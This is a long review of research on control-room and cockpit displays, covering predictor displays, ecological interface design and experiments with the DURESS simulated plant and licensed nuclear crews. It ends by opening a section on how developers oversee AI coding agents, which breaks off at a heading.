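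The user's model is also an assumption. An analyst usually takes it from the manual, but people forget what they have read and sometimes cannot use what they know. Three of the pilots who gave the wrong procedure for abandoning a take-off realised their mistake as soon as Sarter and Woods asked about the automatic throttle. A diagram would show them as having the right model even when they gave the wrong procedure. State diagrams also leave out stress, which can make these problems worse. Barshi and colleagues suggest that fear and the constant shaking of the column reduced the Lion Air crew's ability to reason.

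A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one. If the diagrams are accurate and even a perfect reader of the display can't predict what a button will do, a real operator can't do so reliably, however careful they are. A design that passes gives operators enough information to avoid confusion, but they may still miss that information, particularly if they have to piece it together from several displays while an alarm is sounding.

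## How can a display carry the model for the operator?

Operators may fail to piece together a system's condition from several readings, so designers have tried to do some of that work in advance and show the result on the screen. The simplest displays calculate where an operator's action will lead. Others change the form of a problem so that people can see the answer instead of working it out. Ecological interface design is the most ambitious approach, because it tries to help operators notice faults that no designer foresaw.

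### Showing where an action will lead

Heavy vehicles respond late, so the person controlling one has to act on where it is going rather than where it is. Neal (1996), in *Evaluation of a Display with Both Quickened and Status Information*, gives the example of rolling an aircraft back to level. The pilot moves the stick once to start the roll and again to stop it, timing the second movement by judging how fast the angle is changing. People are particularly poor at perceiving acceleration.

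A quickened display helps by adding speed, and sometimes acceleration, to the position it shows. Henry Birmingham and Franklin Taylor described the technique in 1954, although some researchers trace it back to just after the First World War. Suppose a train driver wants to stop at a mark, and a pointer shows

distance left − 10 × speed,

in metres and metres per second. At 100 metres and 10 metres a second, the pointer reads zero. To keep it there, the driver must slow to 5 metres a second by the 50-metre point and to 1 metre a second by the 10-metre point. The train glides up to the mark, and the driver never has to estimate a braking distance.

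The pointer also read zero when the train was still 100 metres away. Neal considered this the main danger of quickened displays, because they respond to the controls as ordinary displays do, and an operator can mistake one for the other. A pilot swerving to avoid a mountain might see the marker reach the safe position and relax before the aircraft had got there.

Neal had 18 people track a moving target with three displays. The ordinary display showed the actual position, the quickened display showed only the quickened position, and the combined display showed both. After two minutes of practice, people did best with the quickened and combined displays. After ten minutes, the combined display was still the best, but the quickened display was now the worst. By then, people had probably learned to judge speed from the ordinary display, while the quickened display still didn't show them their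 actual error.

An operator using a quickened display does not need a mental model of the system, but the display does not provide one either. In *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Clark, Banks and colleagues describe the operator as a simple amplifier who carries out a response the computer has already worked out. The only difference from full automation is that a person moves the control. The operator can depart from the computer's advice when something unusual happens, but needs other instruments to know when to do so.

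Predictor displays show a system's predicted future separately from its present state. Ziebolz and Paynter proposed the underlying method in 1953, and the psychologist Charles Kelley developed it for human operators. A computer repeatedly runs a model of the system much faster than real time. Each run starts from new sensor readings of the system's present state, and the display draws the predicted result as a curve. In Kelley's example, the model runs at 500 times normal speed and restarts 50 times a second, so each run covers about ten seconds of the future.

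Such a display would have helped the impatient operator of the cold store, where each press of a button lowers the temperature by 2 degrees after three minutes. After four presses, the thermometer still reads 12°C, but the curve shows the temperature dropping to 4°C at the third minute. A fifth press immediately moves the end of the curve down to 2°C, so the operator sees the overshoot in time to avoid making it worse. The prediction has to come from a model that includes the delay, because extending the recent trend would produce a flat line at 12°C.

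The computer must also assume something about what the operator will do next. Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, distinguishes four arrangements:

| Type | What the prediction assumes |
|---|---|
| On-line | The operator leaves the control where it is |
| Off-line | The operator follows some other set course, such as returning the control to neutral |
| Exploratory | The operator tries an action on the model, and sends it to the real system only if the result looks good |
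| Supervisory | An automatic controller is in charge, so the computer models the controller as well |

The supervisory type is closest to the work of most operators in automated plants, because it shows what the automation is about to do. Warner's own experiment tested on-line and exploratory prediction. People had to bring a simulated object to a target and stop it there as quickly as possible. With exploratory prediction, they timed their control movements equally well in every version of the task, and on-line prediction was nearly as good. Without a prediction, they generally did worse the further ahead they had to think.

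These results are encouraging for systems that engineers can model accurately. Clark and colleagues thought predictors could be useful in nuclear control rooms, but noted that nobody fully understood how all the important quantities in a plant affect one another, and that each plant would need its own model. A wrong model can also be hard to spot. If the tank with the unknown leak had a level gauge, a predictor would start every curve at the true level but show it rising at 2 litres a minute, when the water was rising at only 1.5. Each new curve would replace the last, so unless the display kept the old ones, the operator would never see that they had been too high.

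### Changing the form of the problem

A display can also help without calculating anything new. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram Is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, pointed out that a diagram and a written description can contain the same information but take very different amounts of work to use. One of their examples was a system of ropes, pulleys and weights. Someone working from a list of sentences has to search the list at every step for the sentence that mentions the right rope. In a diagram, the next pulley is at the other end of the rope, so the reader can follow the rope to the next fact. The reader can also see some conclusions at a glance. However, a diagram helps only if it puts the right things together and the reader knows how to use it.

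Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, showed that objects can represent the rules of a task as well as its facts. They used versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move objects of different sizes one at a time, under rules about which may go where. In one version the objects were oranges on plates, and people had to remember the rules. In another they were stacked cups full of coffee, and breaking the rules would have spilled the coffee. People found the puzzle easier when the objects enforced more of the rules. The abstract problem was the same each time, but people did less of it in their heads. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an earlier Tower of Hanoi study by Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, which found that an external representation improved performance by reducing the load on memory.

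A poorly chosen picture may not help. In a well-known puzzle, a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Gick and Holyoak found that a diagram did not help people solve the puzzle. Beveridge and Parkins later found that a different diagram did, and argued that the first had failed because it did not make the critical features of the problem stand out.

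A picture can even teach people something false. Vicente and Rasmussen describe schoolchildren who learned arithmetic with a number line marked at the whole numbers. This worked well until they reached fractions and decimals, when some thought there were no numbers between neighbouring marks, or at most one. Like the control engineers in Hollnagel's study, these children had mistaken the display for what it represented.

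The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a good external representation in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). As an airliner slows to land, its crew extend the flaps and slats on the wings in stages, and each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. Before the descent, the crew look up the speeds for the aircraft's weight on a printed card and slide small markers to those speeds on the edge of the airspeed dial. During the approach, when they are busiest, the pilots can see how close the needle is to the next marker instead of having to recall one speed, read another from the dial and subtract.

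Hutchins argued that the markers replace remembering, rather than improve it, by letting pilots judge where a needle is, which people do quickly and well. He concluded that the whole cockpit, including both pilots, the card and the dial, remembers the speeds, so studying one pilot's mind would miss much of how the job gets done. The markers also let each pilot check the other's work.

Speed markers work because airlines know long before a flight which speeds will matter. The notes and altered alarms that nuclear operators made for themselves also worked only when someone knew in advance what to mark.

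### Faults that nobody foresaw

Ecological interface design began as an attempt to help operators in situations where nobody had known what to mark on the display. In the 1960s, Rasmussen and his colleagues at Denmark's Risø laboratory reviewed 29 serious incidents at nuclear installations and 100 air accidents. They concluded that the errors behind these accidents arose when operators met unfamiliar situations that designers had not foreseen or could not have foreseen. In normal conditions, experienced operators could often make up for a bad interface.

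Vicente and Rasmussen divide events into three kinds. Operators handle familiar events by skill. Procedures and automatic protection cover rare events that designers have anticipated. Operators have to improvise when nobody has anticipated the event. Designers usually choose what goes on a display by listing possible accidents and working out which readings an operator would need to diagnose each one. This method cannot provide for an accident that is missing from the list.

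Their alternative starts from how the system behaves when nothing is wrong. A working system obeys constraints, which are relationships between its variables that follow from physical laws and from the way engineers built it. For the tank, the constraint is

rise in level = inflow − outflow.

A fault changes the system, so at least one of the usual constraints stops holding. With 8 litres a minute flowing in and 6 flowing out, the volume of water should rise by 2 litres a minute. If it rises by only 1.5, the operator can tell that something is wrong without a list of faults, even if nobody anticipated the crack through which the water is escaping.

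To detect the broken constraint, the operator has to see every variable in it. If the display omits the level or either of the flows, the operator can't check whether they agree. Nobody can know in advance which constraint will break, so Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that the interface must show all the constraints that matter to the system's goals. Control engineers had already used the same idea to build automatic fault detectors, which compare a model's predictions with the readings, as a state observer does when it calculates a residual. Ecological interface design shows the operator the information needed for this comparison and leaves the diagnosis to them.

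Conventional control rooms make this comparison difficult, even when they display all the readings. Their designers typically gave every sensor its own indicator. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, imagine someone tying shoelaces with such a display. The person types commands to two robot arms and watches 15 meters, which show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. Every position is available, but the person would struggle to tie a bow or notice that a lace had snapped.

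They compare such meters to a ruler, which helps someone find the area of a shape only if they know the right formula and do the calculation. A planimeter, a device with an arm that traces the shape's outline, gives the area directly. They wanted displays to work like planimeters, measuring what the operator cares about. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do, such as whether they can sit on an object, without first calculating its dimensions.

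### Five levels of description

The designer finds the constraints by describing the system with an abstraction hierarchy. Vicente and Rasmussen illustrate it with DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated plant they used for research. Two streams of water, each with a pump and three valves, can supply either of two heated reservoirs. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C, with enough water in each to meet a changing outside demand. The controls take time to have an effect, and heating an empty reservoir damages it.

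| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supplying enough water at the right temperatures |
| Abstract function | The flows and balances that must hold | Mass and energy entering, stored and leaving |
| Generalised function | The jobs that produce those flows | Supplying, storing, heating and removing water |
| Physical function | The components and their settings | Pumps, valves and heaters |
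| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | The layout of the pipes and reservoirs |

Every level describes the whole plant. The level above any item explains why it is there, and the level below shows how it does its job. The heater, for instance, is there to supply heat, which the plant needs to keep its energy in balance and its water at the right temperature.

These links shorten a search. Vicente and Rasmussen give the example of someone repairing a television, who first works out that the power supply is at fault and then examines only the components that serve it. An ordinary parts list would not allow this, because components in the same cabinet may serve different purposes. The higher levels also contain less detail, so an operator can check whether the plant is meeting its goals without looking at every valve.

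The links also show side effects. In DURESS, adding cold water to raise the volume also lowers the temperature, but adding heat does not change the volume. An operator should therefore get the volume right first. In an experiment with a similar system, Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak found that most people had discovered this strategy after 12 trials.

Vicente and Rasmussen cite several studies as evidence that people naturally think this way. Researchers recorded electronics technicians, programmers and nuclear plant operators as they solved problems, and matched their remarks to levels of a hierarchy. In nearly all the studies, people started with general functions and worked down to details. This shows that the hierarchy is compatible with how experts work, but it is weaker evidence that they have such a hierarchy in their heads, since a researcher can sort many kinds of remarks into five levels.

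### The three principles

The hierarchy determines what to show, and Vicente and Rasmussen give three principles for how to show it, one for each of Rasmussen's levels of control.

To support skilled action, a display should let the operator act on it directly, for example by dragging a valve's pointer to a new setting instead of typing a command. It should also group small items into larger patterns, just as practice joins small movements into longer ones. A trained musician, for example, reads a run of notes as one pattern and plays it as one movement.

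For rule-based action, each constraint should have its own consistent cue on the screen. The water level that misled the operators at Three Mile Island was not such a cue. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the display should have let them see directly that the reactor's cooling circuit had reached boiling conditions. A cue tied to the physics of the process stays valid when a rule of thumb fails, so the operator can respond to the screen and still do what careful reasoning would have led to. Leo Beltracchi designed such a display for nuclear plants. It plots the temperature of the water and steam against their entropy, and it was installed at one experimental reactor.

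The display should show the abstraction hierarchy to help operators reason about unfamiliar problems. The hierarchy serves as a mental model outside the operator's head, so an operator considering an action can follow its consequences on the screen instead of trying to remember how everything is connected.

The principles can conflict. A display that makes routine control as easy as possible may leave out information the operator needs to solve a new problem. Vicente and Rasmussen would sacrifice some ease of use in that case, because a disaster is most likely when operators have to go beyond what the display shows.

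### From equations to shapes

A conventional display for DURESS would show a diagram of the pipes with the component settings and the reservoirs' temperatures and volumes. Vicente and Rasmussen kept this diagram and added the two levels it left out. A bar next to each valve's setting shows how much water is flowing through the valve. If a valve is open but its bar drops to zero, something has blocked the flow.

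To the right of the diagram, the display draws the mass balance of each reservoir as a shape. A horizontal bar at the top shows how fast water flows in, and one at the bottom shows how fast it flows out. A line joins the ends of the two bars, and a scale at the side shows the volume. When the top bar is longer, the shape looks like a funnel filling up, and the slope of the line shows how fast the volume should rise. When the bottom bar is longer, the volume should fall, and when the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the volume should stay constant. A second shape does the same for energy, with different shading for heat from the heater and heat that arrives with the water.

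The temperature depends on both shapes. If energy is measured from water at 0°C,

temperature = energy / (volume × a constant),

so doubling the volume without adding energy halves the temperature. The display turns this division into a diagonal line between the two shapes. The line becomes steeper as the volume rises. A horizontal line runs from the energy scale to the diagonal, then turns and drops to the temperature scale. The steeper the diagonal, the further the line travels before meeting it, and the lower the temperature it points to. The operator can watch the division happen without doing it.

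The operator can use this arrangement to search for a fault. If the temperature drifts and the diagonal has moved, the operator should look at the mass balance. If the diagonal hasn't moved, the fault is in the energy balance, and the operator can check whether the input or the output has changed. If the input has changed, the shading shows whether the heater or the incoming water is responsible.

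### What a leak looks like

Vicente and Rasmussen trace the effects of a leak up the hierarchy. The leak disturbs the storage of water and heat, then the balances of mass and energy, and finally threatens the plant's goals. On a display of this kind, the tank's operator would see a top bar 8 units long and a bottom bar 6 units long, with the line sloping as it should for a rise of 2 litres a minute. But the volume on the scale beside it would rise by only 1.5 litres a minute, so after ten minutes the scale would read 5 litres less than it should.

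The discrepancy is visible on the screen, but it is not obvious. The shape correctly indicates that the tank is filling, so the operator has to compare the slope of a line with the speed of a marker to notice that it is filling too slowly. An operator who suspects a leak can make it much easier to see by setting both flows to 6 litres a minute. The line is then vertical, which means the volume should stay constant, but the volume falls by half a litre every minute. A designer could also draw the measured rate of change as a second line next to the expected one, so that any gap would be visible immediately.

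The two balances together can distinguish faults that look alike on a single instrument. When the tank had only a thermometer, the operator could not tell extra water from a weak heater. On this display, if the heater runs at half power, the volume behaves normally but the stored energy rises more slowly than its shape predicts. A leak makes both fall short, because the escaping water carries heat away. For the same reason, a leak does not directly change the temperature, so an operator watching only the thermometer could miss it.

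### The conditions

Vicente and Rasmussen set out several conditions that the method depends on. One is that designers have to know the constraints, since they cannot display a relationship they don't understand. This is easier for a tank of water, which obeys known laws, than for a process that nobody can describe with equations.

Sensors also have to measure the variables. The inflow bar should show a reading from a flow meter, because a figure calculated from the valve setting would look normal even if the valve were blocked. When no sensor exists, Vicente and Rasmussen suggest that a computer can sometimes work out the missing value, for example with a state observer. If the computer only added up the flows, this would not expose the tank's leak, because a value calculated from a constraint cannot show that the constraint has broken.

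Finally, noise must not hide the deviation. Readings always vary a little, and no model is exact, so the display will show small discrepancies even when nothing is wrong. If the level gauge can be off by a litre in either direction, a shortfall of half a litre after one minute could be gauge error, but a shortfall of 5 litres after ten minutes is too large for that. A slow leak therefore takes time to show, however good the display is. In 1992 Vicente and Rasmussen called for experiments on how well operators cope with such noise.

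Even when all these conditions hold, the operator may not look at the display or may misread it. The display may also omit something that a fault makes important. In the shoelace example, tension in the lace would be the best sign that it had snapped, but none of the 15 meters shows tension. Vicente and Rasmussen reply that the conservation of mass and energy holds during any fault, so operators always have something reliable to reason from. If water leaks, for example, it leaves by a route that the display's balance omits, so the balance no longer adds up. This works for physical processes, but a system without conservation laws would need some other relationship that holds just as reliably.

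### Neither a simple display nor all the data

An ecological interface doesn't need a particular look, nor must it be very simple, though people often assume otherwise. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?*, an essay by one of the method's developers, presents four examples with little visual resemblance. One is the DURESS display. The others show pilots the energy of their aircraft during a landing, doctors a patient's risk of heart disease, and military commanders the balance of forces in a battle. The designers of all four started by looking for the constraints of the work.

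The DURESS display contains everything in the diagram it replaces and more, so it is more crowded. A much simpler display could combine the whole plant into one light or score, but it would lose information. The heart disease display gives the total risk and shows how much cholesterol, blood pressure and other measurements each contribute to it, so a doctor can see what to treat.

A display also has to arrange the data so that the important relationships stand out. In *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) write that the older interfaces ecological interface design set out to replace typically contained all the necessary data but lacked such an arrangement. Which data belong on the screen also depends on the task. A display that helps pilots avoid a mountain has to allow for the few seconds an aircraft needs to pull up into a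 climb. Those seconds don't matter when planning a whole flight, so van Paassen and colleagues left them out of their flight-planning display.

The essay argues that a display should shape operators' mental models instead of matching them. The landing display, for example, came from engineers who had found that autopilots were more stable when they controlled an aircraft's energy, and most pilots doubted that it would help them. Shaping operators' models makes sense if those models are as incomplete as the evidence suggests, but it requires a lot of trust in the designers, because everyone who uses the display will learn any mistakes in the designers' model of the process.

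## Do such displays improve operators' reasoning?

In most experiments, people find faults faster and cope better with unfamiliar conditions when they use an ecological display instead of a conventional one. There is less evidence that they understand the system better afterward. Research on puzzles even suggests the opposite, because people sometimes plan more carefully when an interface is awkward to use.

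### Half a minute to find a fault

In *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, Vicente (1991) found that nobody had yet tested an interface built on an abstraction hierarchy against any other kind, so he ran an experiment with DURESS, the simulated plant with two heated reservoirs.

The participants in *Memory recall in a process control system* (Vicente, 1992) were twelve graduate students in mechanical or nuclear engineering and twelve who had never majored in science or engineering. Over four to six hours, they watched 25- to 30-second recordings of the plant. Everyone used both a conventional diagram of the pipes and components and the ecological display, which adds flow bars and balance shapes to that diagram. Some recordings showed normal running, and others showed a leak, a blocked valve or a change in the temperature of the incoming water. Half were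 scrambled, so that the readings no longer obeyed the laws of physics. After each recording the screen went blank, and the participants estimated the final values of 34 variables and said what had happened.

Participants diagnosed events more accurately with the ecological display. On the strictest score, which required the exact type of event, 11 of the 12 engineers did better with it and none did worse. Among the non-engineers, seven did better and four did worse, a split that could easily be chance. This suggests that people need some knowledge of the physics to benefit, but the evidence is mixed, because an analysis of variance found no reliable difference between the groups in how much the display helped. Vicente put more weight on the person-by-person comparison because the wide variation in the non-engineers' scores could have hidden an effect among the engineers.

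In the memory test, Vicente checked whether each person's 34 estimates were consistent with one another under the plant's normal laws. With the ecological display, the estimates were less consistent after a scrambled recording, as they should have been. With the conventional display, they were equally consistent whether or not the recording had made physical sense. The conventional display showed only 16 of the 34 variables, so people had to work out the rest, presumably by assuming that the plant was behaving normally. Filling gaps this way can hide evidence that something is wrong.

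However, the participants only watched recordings, and they knew some would contain faults. Operators also have to control the plant, often for weeks without a fault.

### Weeks and months of control

Pawlak and Vicente (1996) had two groups practice controlling DURESS for four weeks, one with a conventional display and the other with an ecological display. The groups performed equally well in normal running, but the ecological group diagnosed faults better. Pawlak and Vicente also gave people a second task to do at the same time, to find out what kind of mental effort each display required. The conventional display demanded more verbal thinking and the ecological display more spatial thinking. The designers wanted this shift, but it doesn't mean the work took less effort overall.

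*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes another DURESS experiment, in which participants started up, adjusted and shut down the plant over six months and dealt with routine and unusual faults. Those with the ecological display detected faults sooner, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster. Individuals differed substantially, but the overall advantage after so much practice makes it unlikely that the display helps only beginners.

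In *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente set out to remove a weakness of fault experiments. When people control a plant themselves, a fault can be serious for one person and irrelevant to another who isn't using the failed component. A group that does better during faults may also just be better at running the plant in general. To show that a display helps people adapt, an experimenter has to give everyone the same disturbance and measure how much each group's performance drops.

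Hajdukiewicz and Vicente had 16 engineering students control the plant for about 25 hours each, half with each display. In each of 80 trials, the students had to start the plant and hold it on target for five minutes. In the last 20 trials, all the components responded at an altered speed, anywhere from ten times faster to ten times slower than normal. The students with the ecological display were already faster before this change, unlike those in Pawlak and Vicente's experiment. The change also slowed them less than it slowed the other students.

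A second experiment tested why the display helped. Another 16 people practised with the ecological display for 60 trials. In the last 20 trials, the plant behaved normally but some of the display's scales varied from trial to trial. For half the people, the scales of the balance shapes varied, so a vertical line no longer meant that inflow equalled outflow. For the other half, the scales of individual components varied.

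| Display | What changed in the last 20 trials | Increase in time to complete a trial | Increase in time spent swinging around the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Speed of the components | 43% | 112% |
| Ecological | Speed of the components | 24% | 58% |
| Ecological | Scales of the components | 14% | 110% |
| Ecological | Scales of the balance shapes | 33% | 228% |

In the first experiment, the change of speed roughly doubled the time both groups took to first reach the target. The ecological display helped afterwards, when people were trying to keep the plant there. The second experiment suggests that they did this largely by watching the balance shapes, as Vicente and Rasmussen had intended. It also reveals a risk, because people who steer by a shape can be misled if a faulty sensor or a designer's mistake distorts it.

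The students also wrote instructions for running the plant. After the change of speed, all eight with the ecological display described adjusting their actions to how the plant was responding, compared with no more than half of the others. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente took this as a sign that the ecological group was controlling the flows of mass and energy rather than following a fixed sequence of valve settings. The record of the students' actions showed a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

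Two of the eight students with the conventional display coped well with the altered speeds. They had discovered that, on the display's scales, the first heater's setting should equal the demand for water from its reservoir, and the second heater's setting should be a third of the demand from its own reservoir. The rule makes sense if the water arrives at 10°C, because heating it to 40°C then takes three times as much energy as heating it to 20°C. In the second experiment, two of the eight people with distorted balance shapes were also unaffected, because they calculated what the shapes no longer showed. A poor display can evidently lead some people to analyze the system carefully. But most participants didn't do this, and those who did had found a rule simple enough to use in their heads.

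### Licensed operators

Running a nuclear plant is very different from the students' task of controlling two reservoirs. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested six licensed crews in a detailed simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor identical to the crews' own plant. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the turbine operator in each two-person crew.

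The researchers compared these displays with a computerised version of the plant's original panels, and with an improved version to which experts had added small trend graphs and other graphics. After seven hours of training, each crew worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the disturbances in only three of them. In each scenario, the crew monitored for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then dealt with the problem for 30 to 40 minutes. A process expert awarded up to three points for each action on a list prepared in advance.

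The ecological displays gave operators a marked advantage only in monitoring before the first alarm, during events that no procedure covered. In other situations, performance was much the same with all three displays. The advantage is useful because an operator who notices an unforeseen problem before the alarm has more time to stop it from growing. Lau and colleagues had also expected the displays to help operators resolve such problems, but they found no sign of this.

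The result also rests on few observations. Each combination of the three displays, two scenario types and two phases has only six scores, one from each crew. The effect accounted for about 12% of the variation in performance, after statistical adjustment for workload. However, the ecological displays were new to these operators, while the traditional ones reproduced panels from their own plant, so longer training might have produced a larger advantage.

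Burns and colleagues (2008) found a similar pattern when they studied situation awareness in this research programme. The ecological displays helped in scenarios the plant's designers had not planned for, but not in scenarios with a procedure. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, was less positive, based on tests with six crews at the same simulator. Operators new to the ecological displays had about the same situation awareness as with traditional ones, and Kwok expected a benefit only with more training and experience.

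Russian researchers have tried ecological displays with nuclear operators too. Anokhin and Ivkin's *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity* describes a four-month trial at the Leningrad plant's simulator, in which six licensed operators used a display for the drums that separate steam from water. Anokhin (2017) reports considerable reductions in mental load, reaction time and errors in experiments at nuclear plants. These findings are encouraging, but like most evidence on ecological displays, they come from people who develop such displays.

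### Beyond physical processes

Trials with licensed operators are scarce. *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* (2008), a longer account of the reactor experiment, says that the shortage of tests in realistic settings was holding back the nuclear industry's use of the method. Bennett and Flach's 2019 review, also called *Ecological Interface Design*, concluded that the method had been remarkably successful where physical laws govern the work, as in process control, but that researchers had largely ignored work that depends on people's intentions, such as searching for information. McIlroy and Stanton (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design Two Decades On*, found that 40% of the applications they reviewed did not cite Rasmussen's distinction between skills, rules and knowledge, although the method's design principles depend on it. A display labelled "ecological" may therefore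 follow only part of the method, so its results, good or bad, are weaker evidence about the rest.

Factory scheduling lies between these two kinds of work, because machines limit what a factory can produce but managers decide what it should produce and by when. Six graduate students at Wright State University supervised a simulated factory in which automation moved parts between machines. The students could move a part up the queue, change what a machine was doing, or change how many parts were in progress. They had to meet production targets while keeping lateness and stock as low as possible.

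The experiment separately varied how students saw the factory and how they controlled it. One pair of interfaces showed the factory's progress graphically, while the other pair showed numbers and text on several pages, one page at a time. Within each pair, one interface let students drag parts with a mouse, and the other required a series of key presses. Every student used all four interfaces in each of eight sessions.

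The mouse mainly improved the handling of commands, while the graphics mainly improved production. In all 36 comparisons where a graphical and a text interface differed significantly on a measure of production, the graphical one was better. These comparisons are not independent, because many of the measures overlap and all come from the same six people. On average, students brought parts forward before they were late only when they had both the graphics and the mouse.

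Besides presenting information as text, the text interfaces left out how well the factory was meeting its goals and spread the remaining information over several pages. The experiment therefore shows that the graphical interfaces helped, but not which of these differences was responsible. An earlier round with the same students, in which the production targets never changed, found no significant difference on most measures. The experimenters suspected that the factory had been too predictable. That fits the DURESS results, where a better display made the most difference when something unexpected happened.

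### After the display has gone

All these experiments measured people's performance while they had the display. A display could improve performance by replacing their reasoning, without improving their mental models. One way to test this is to measure how they perform after the display is removed.

Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1998), in *A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design*, studied what people learned over six months with DURESS. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, say that some users of the ecological display organised their knowledge around the plant's functions and goals, while others learned only the surface of the display because they did not actively reflect on what it showed them. None of the participants had initial training, so they had to discover how the plant worked while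 running it. The evidence of what they knew came from instructions they wrote afterwards, which may have made their methods look more orderly than they were.

Borst and colleagues tried to avoid both problems in an experiment on air traffic control. They taught 16 aerospace students five rules for keeping aircraft apart, such as sending the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. Half the students also trained with an ecological display, which draws the controlled aircraft's available speeds and headings around it and shades those that would bring it too close to another aircraft. The shading lets students see why a rule works, since the slower aircraft usually has more unshaded space on the side that takes it behind the faster one.

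On the second day, the researchers removed the display, and both groups practised with an ordinary radar screen. The students then worked through five short scenarios with three aircraft each while thinking aloud. In two of the scenarios, the third aircraft made the usual rule unsafe. The researchers excluded one unusual student from each group, leaving seven in each.

The groups did not differ reliably in how well they recognised and resolved conflicts. In the scenario that caused the most errors, three of the seven students who had trained without the display chose the wrong aircraft to move, compared with one of the seven who had trained with it, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion. The display group sent aircraft on significantly shorter detours in four of the five scenarios. Their comments also suggested a different way of thinking, as they weighed possible solutions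 against the wider goals of the job in 11 of their 35 attempts, compared with 4 of 35 for the other group.

This is the best evidence here that an ecological display can change how people reason after it is removed, although two half-days of training are too short to show much about lasting effects. The display group also tended to respond more slowly, perhaps because they were thinking harder or because losing a display they had relied on confused them. Borst and colleagues point out that a student could use the display without understanding it, by turning an aircraft until its speed marker leaves the shaded area. That avoids the conflict but may send the aircraft in front of the other one instead of behind it.

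In flight training, the benefit seems to have come early. In *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness* (2017), Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues taught novice pilots to control a simulated aircraft's path and speed. Those with an ecological display did better at first than those without one, and they flew more consistently without reporting more mental effort. By the end of training, the two groups performed about equally well.

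### Can a harder interface make people think?

If a good display can leave some people with only surface knowledge, an interface that is harder to use might teach them more. Several puzzle experiments support this idea. In Svendsen (1991), people who solved the Tower of Hanoi by typing commands took longer over their moves but made fewer mistakes than people who moved the discs directly on the screen. When O'Hara and Payne (1998) made moves in a sliding-tile puzzle more laborious to enter, people planned further ahead and needed fewer moves.

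Christof van Nimwegen, who was interested in planning, gave people a puzzle in which the software either showed which moves the rules allowed or left them to work this out. Those who had to work it out planned more and made fewer unnecessary moves. This does not necessarily conflict with Zhang and Norman's finding that the Tower of Hanoi became easier when cups of coffee enforced its rules, because a puzzle can be easier to solve while giving people less reason to plan.

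Making information harder to reach can also help people recover from interruptions. Patrick, Morgan and Smy (2011), in *Exploiting the soft constraints hypothesis to mitigate interruption effects*, gave people problems with a target arrangement that was either easy or hard to look up, then interrupted them with another task. After interruptions of 8 or 13 seconds, people whose target was hard to look up resumed work faster than the others. After 13 seconds, they also finished the problem in fewer moves. They had probably memorized more of the target, as students did when Gray and colleagues made them wait to see a pattern of blocks.

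These benefits sometimes come with drawbacks. Patrick and colleagues recall an earlier pattern-copying experiment in which making information harder to access reduced forgetting after interruptions but made the whole task take longer. In earlier problem-solving studies, by contrast, people planned more without taking longer overall. Harder access did harm in Gray and Fu's video-recorder experiment because the task needed little planning, so extra thought could not improve much.

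### Puzzles that wait and processes that don't

Comparing the tasks helps reconcile the two bodies of research. A sliding-tile puzzle does not change while someone thinks, so a plan made slowly is as good as one made quickly. But a reservoir keeps filling while an operator works out the best valve setting, and that setting may no longer be the best by the time the operator finds it.

People in Patrick and colleagues' experiment could also trust what they had memorised, because the target arrangement did not change during the interruption, whereas a remembered tank level soon goes out of date. With enough effort, they could look up everything they needed, but operators cannot look up a variable that the interface never shows.

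The effect of an aid also depends on what it shows. Software that marks the permitted moves lets people choose among them without thinking about where they lead. An ecological display shows the relationships that make an action good or bad, and leaves the choice open. The air traffic students who trained with such a display considered more options after losing it, which suggests that not every aid discourages thought. However, the experiment did not compare the two kinds of aid directly, because nobody trained with one that simply recommended the next action.

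The factory experiment comes closest to testing an awkward interface in a changing process. Moving a part by keyboard took many key presses, much like the laborious moves in O'Hara and Payne's puzzle. The simulation paused while students entered a command, so slow typing could not delay production. Even so, students with the keyboard were worse at deciding which parts to bring forward. The extra work did not improve their planning and may have distracted them from the state of the factory. Six students are too few to show that difficult controls never help in a changing process, but the result does not support making controls difficult on purpose.

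The puzzle experiments give a reason to slow operators down before an action they cannot easily undo, provided that the process can safely wait. A designer could require an operator to state the expected result before opening a valve, while keeping the level and flows visible. This would make the action take more effort without making it harder to find out what is going on. The prediction could also be compared with what happens next, and an operator who has learned only how the display looks would often predict wrongly.

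## What can people overseeing AI agents see and miss?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human involvement. The person who gives an agent a task and is responsible for the result is an operator, much like the supervisor of an automated plant. Most research on how people oversee agents concerns coding agents, which edit a program's files, run commands and report back to a software developer.

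Finished code, unlike the water level in a reservoir, doesn't change while a developer reviews it, so a developer with enough time could check every line. But agents can write code faster than people can read it, and developers often rely on what the interface shows them.

### What reaches the developer

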